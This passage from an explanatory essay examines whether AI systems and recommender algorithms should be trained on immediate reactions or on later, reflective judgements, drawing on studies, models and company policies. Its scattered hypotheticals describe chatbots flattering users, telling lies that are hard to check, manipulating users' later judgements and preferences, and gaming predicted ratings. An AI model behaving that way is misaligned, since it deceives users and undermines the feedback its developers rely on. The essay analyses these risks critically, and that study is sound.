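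This experiment doesn't really compare quick responses with slow ones, because people said what they wanted moments after reading each tweet. Stopping to answer a question is more reflective than typing an angry reply, but they had no chance to think it over overnight.

Some kinds of engagement fit people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to express the users' own values (a correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed other values (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts fitted their stated values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but their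 replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. The finding about replies needs checking, since it is based on only about 65 of them. If it holds, X has made an unfortunate choice by reportedly giving a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

### Two selves and one user

A platform that is trying to benefit its users could still make them worse off by maximizing how much they use it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) with a model in which each user has an impulsive self that wants the next video whenever the last one was tempting, and a reflective self that wants to watch for a while and then do something else.

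The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested. After that, videos are worth nothing to it.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that a video is tempting enough for the impulsive self to go straight on to the next one.

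The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains *v* − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the person watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, each of which costs W. So, on average,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (*v* − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the value would be negative. Temptation (p) adds to the number of videos watched and subtracts from the value. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and W is 1:

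| | q | p | Videos watched | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting videos | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more tempting videos | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the first two changes raise the average visit from five videos to six, but one leaves the user better off and the other worse off. The platform can't tell from the length of visits which has happened. If it keeps making videos more tempting, use will climb steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, use is highest when the value of visiting has fallen to zero.

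In the model, more temptation can make the user better off, up to a point, if tempting videos are also the ones the user values more on reflection.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right. Someone who watches silly videos for an hour after a hard day may enjoy every minute and disapprove the next morning, and it isn't obvious that the later judgement should count for more. But a person can also feel an impulse to watch the next video without liking it much, as in Robinson and Berridge's work on addiction. In that case, their feelings while watching would support the reflective self's judgement, and a record of those feelings could reveal a problem that their behavior hides.

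In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that algorithms tend to learn about the impulsive self. Fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. The algorithm then shows people more of what provokes such responses, and their responses become its next training data. Lerman makes this argument about platforms in general and does not test it on a specific one.

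### A hundred reactions to an honest answer

Collecting more reactions doesn't help if they are wrong on average. Suppose writers ask a chatbot whether their novels are ready to send to an agent, and none of the novels is. The honest answer is worth 1 point more to a writer than a flattering one, because it leads to a better draft, but it lowers the writer's immediate mood by 2 points relative to flattery. If reactions reflect both effects, the honest answer will score 1 − 2 = −1 relative to the flattering one.

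Individual reactions also vary for unrelated reasons, say with a standard deviation of 3. A single reaction then favors the honest answer about 37% of the time, so a developer who looked at a handful would see mixed results and might reserve judgement. The average of 100 reactions will be about −1, with a standard error of 3/√100 = 0.3 and a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to −0.4. The developer would now be wrongly confident that flattery is better for writers.

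Later judgements might be less biased but noisier. Suppose that after a few months writers still undervalue the honest answer, but only by half a point, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 6 because so much else has happened to them. These ratings will average about +0.5, which has the correct sign. But with 100 ratings the standard error is 0.6, which is too large to tell whether honesty is better. The developer would need about 600 ratings to be reasonably sure that it is.

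Using a few later judgements to estimate the bias in immediate reactions, then applying the same correction to all of them, can introduce new errors because different answers lower people's mood by different amounts. Suppose bad news lowers mood by 2 points, so the developer adds 2 points to every reaction to a critical answer. A needlessly rude answer might be worth no more than a polite one and lower mood by only half a point. The correction would raise its average reaction from −0.5 to +1.5, and the developer would train the chatbot to be rude.

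### Which signal should decide?

Hedonists, such as Bentham, hold that pleasure and pain are all that ultimately matters, so a considered judgement is useful only as evidence of how people feel. But a hedonist has no reason to train a chatbot on immediate reactions alone, because later feelings count too. The writer's disappointment tonight matters, and so does the misery after forty agents have turned the novel down.

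In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the concept of "preference" is too limited to define human values. He proposes that values are mental representations to which the brain has attached feelings. These feelings encode how rewarding the brain expects things to be, and they vary with context. On this view, a reaction is a sample of how someone values something in one situation, and a value learner would need samples from many. The introduction to the *Valence series*, a set of essays about the brain, also connects values closely to valence, but it uses "valence" to mean something nearer to motivation than to pleasure, so its view shouldn't be counted as hedonism.

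Other methods start from choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program observes what someone does and infers which goals would make that behavior sensible. People give something up when they choose, unlike when they smile, but the program has to assume something about how they make mistakes. If it assumes that people mostly choose what is best for them, it will infer that the user in the two-selves model values the eighth video.

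A third group gives priority to considered judgement. Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord want AI systems to learn from the values people articulate when they reflect on how to make a meaningful choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor standards that suit an AI system's social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. These standards would also reflect considered judgement, but a collective judgement that could overrule what a particular user would say after thinking it over.

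*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests asking people what they think of their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender system with this information could stop recommending such films, or suggest a mild mushroom risotto. Ashton and Franklin expect these higher-level preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A burger bar across the road may change what someone wants for lunch, but it probably won't change whether they want to be healthy.

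Most proposals for real systems combine signals. Milli and colleagues want platforms to keep using engagement but give much more weight to what users say they want. They report that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay. But engagement still dominates, partly because surveys produce much less data. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists optimizing for long-term outcomes and using feedback other than behavior among the field's open problems.

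Developers who mix the two signals still face the disagreement, because they have to choose the weights. In the novel example, giving the immediate reactions (−1) and the later judgements (+0.5) equal weight produces an average of −0.25, which still favors flattery. The average favors honesty only if the later judgements get more than two-thirds of the weight.

### Problems with waiting

A later judgement is useful when the person has learned something relevant in the meantime, as the shoppers had. Otherwise, the delay can make the judgement worse.

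People make the best of bad outcomes, as the assistant professors who were refused tenure seem to have done. This is good for them, but it makes their later judgements less reliable for training. A man who moved to the wrong city on a chatbot's poor advice may, two years later, praise the advice for teaching him resilience.

People can also blame good advice for bad luck. If a chatbot correctly says that a train is nearly always on time, but the train then breaks down, the passenger may rate the answer poorly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much this kind of hindsight bias affected their participants' later judgements. People also remember experiences in biased ways, such as giving too much weight to how they ended.

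Later judgements don't account for the many errors that users never discover. In the study of shoppers, people who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of buying a good television would not have been marked down for it. Undiscovered lies would also go unpenalized, so training on later judgements could favor lies that are hard to check. Liang and colleagues also simulated evaluators who had all the relevant facts, which real users hardly ever have.

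A system that can manipulate a person's immediate reaction may also be able to manipulate their later judgement. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender system told to respect people's higher-level preferences could try to change those preferences instead. Simulated hindsight offers some protection because the simulator doesn't need the chatbot's replies as input, whereas a real user has read them and may have talked to the chatbot every day since. If the father's home assistant were trained on his opinion at the end of each month, it could spend the month persuading him that the nursery's messages weren't worth reading.

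Finally, later judgements arrive late, and there are few of them. How long to wait depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues prove that judging outcomes after only N steps can distort the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where the rewards are for a single step and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over 1 point, the distortion could be as large as 3.1 points after 10 steps, but no more than about 0.05 after 50. A rating two days after a conversation may be plenty for a recipe and nearly useless for advice about a marriage.

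Even when users give a later judgement, it is hard to tell which part of a long conversation led to it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, suggest two substitutes that would speed up training. Developers could reward features of individual replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Or they could train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out. But a predicted judgement is still a proxy, and a chatbot could learn to earn high predictions without earning better judgements from users.

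Anderson and colleagues call for companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, using follow-up questions asked days or weeks later. They answer the objection that follow-ups are biased, sparse and intrusive by arguing that companies already optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and is not audited. They answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that people could choose the mode, see the reasons for advice they disagree with, and overrule it. These are fair answers for someone who chooses the mode in a calm moment, but they work less well for someone who switches it off at midnight because they dislike its advice not to text an ex-partner again.

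### What the companies say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they don't want to maximize short-term approval. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, warns that technology can serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It says that Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This is close to putting considered judgement first, although the constitution also warns against paternalism. Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse, since few people say so when they ask for help.

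OpenAI instructs its models not to be sycophantic in the Model Spec, its published guide to how they should behave. In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, the company said it cared less about how much time people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do. It said it also pays attention to whether they return.

In the two-selves model, returning is better evidence of what people value than staying for a long time, because the reflective self decides whether to visit and the impulsive self can only prolong the visit. But in practice people also open apps on impulse, and some may return to a chatbot because it told them their novel was ready.
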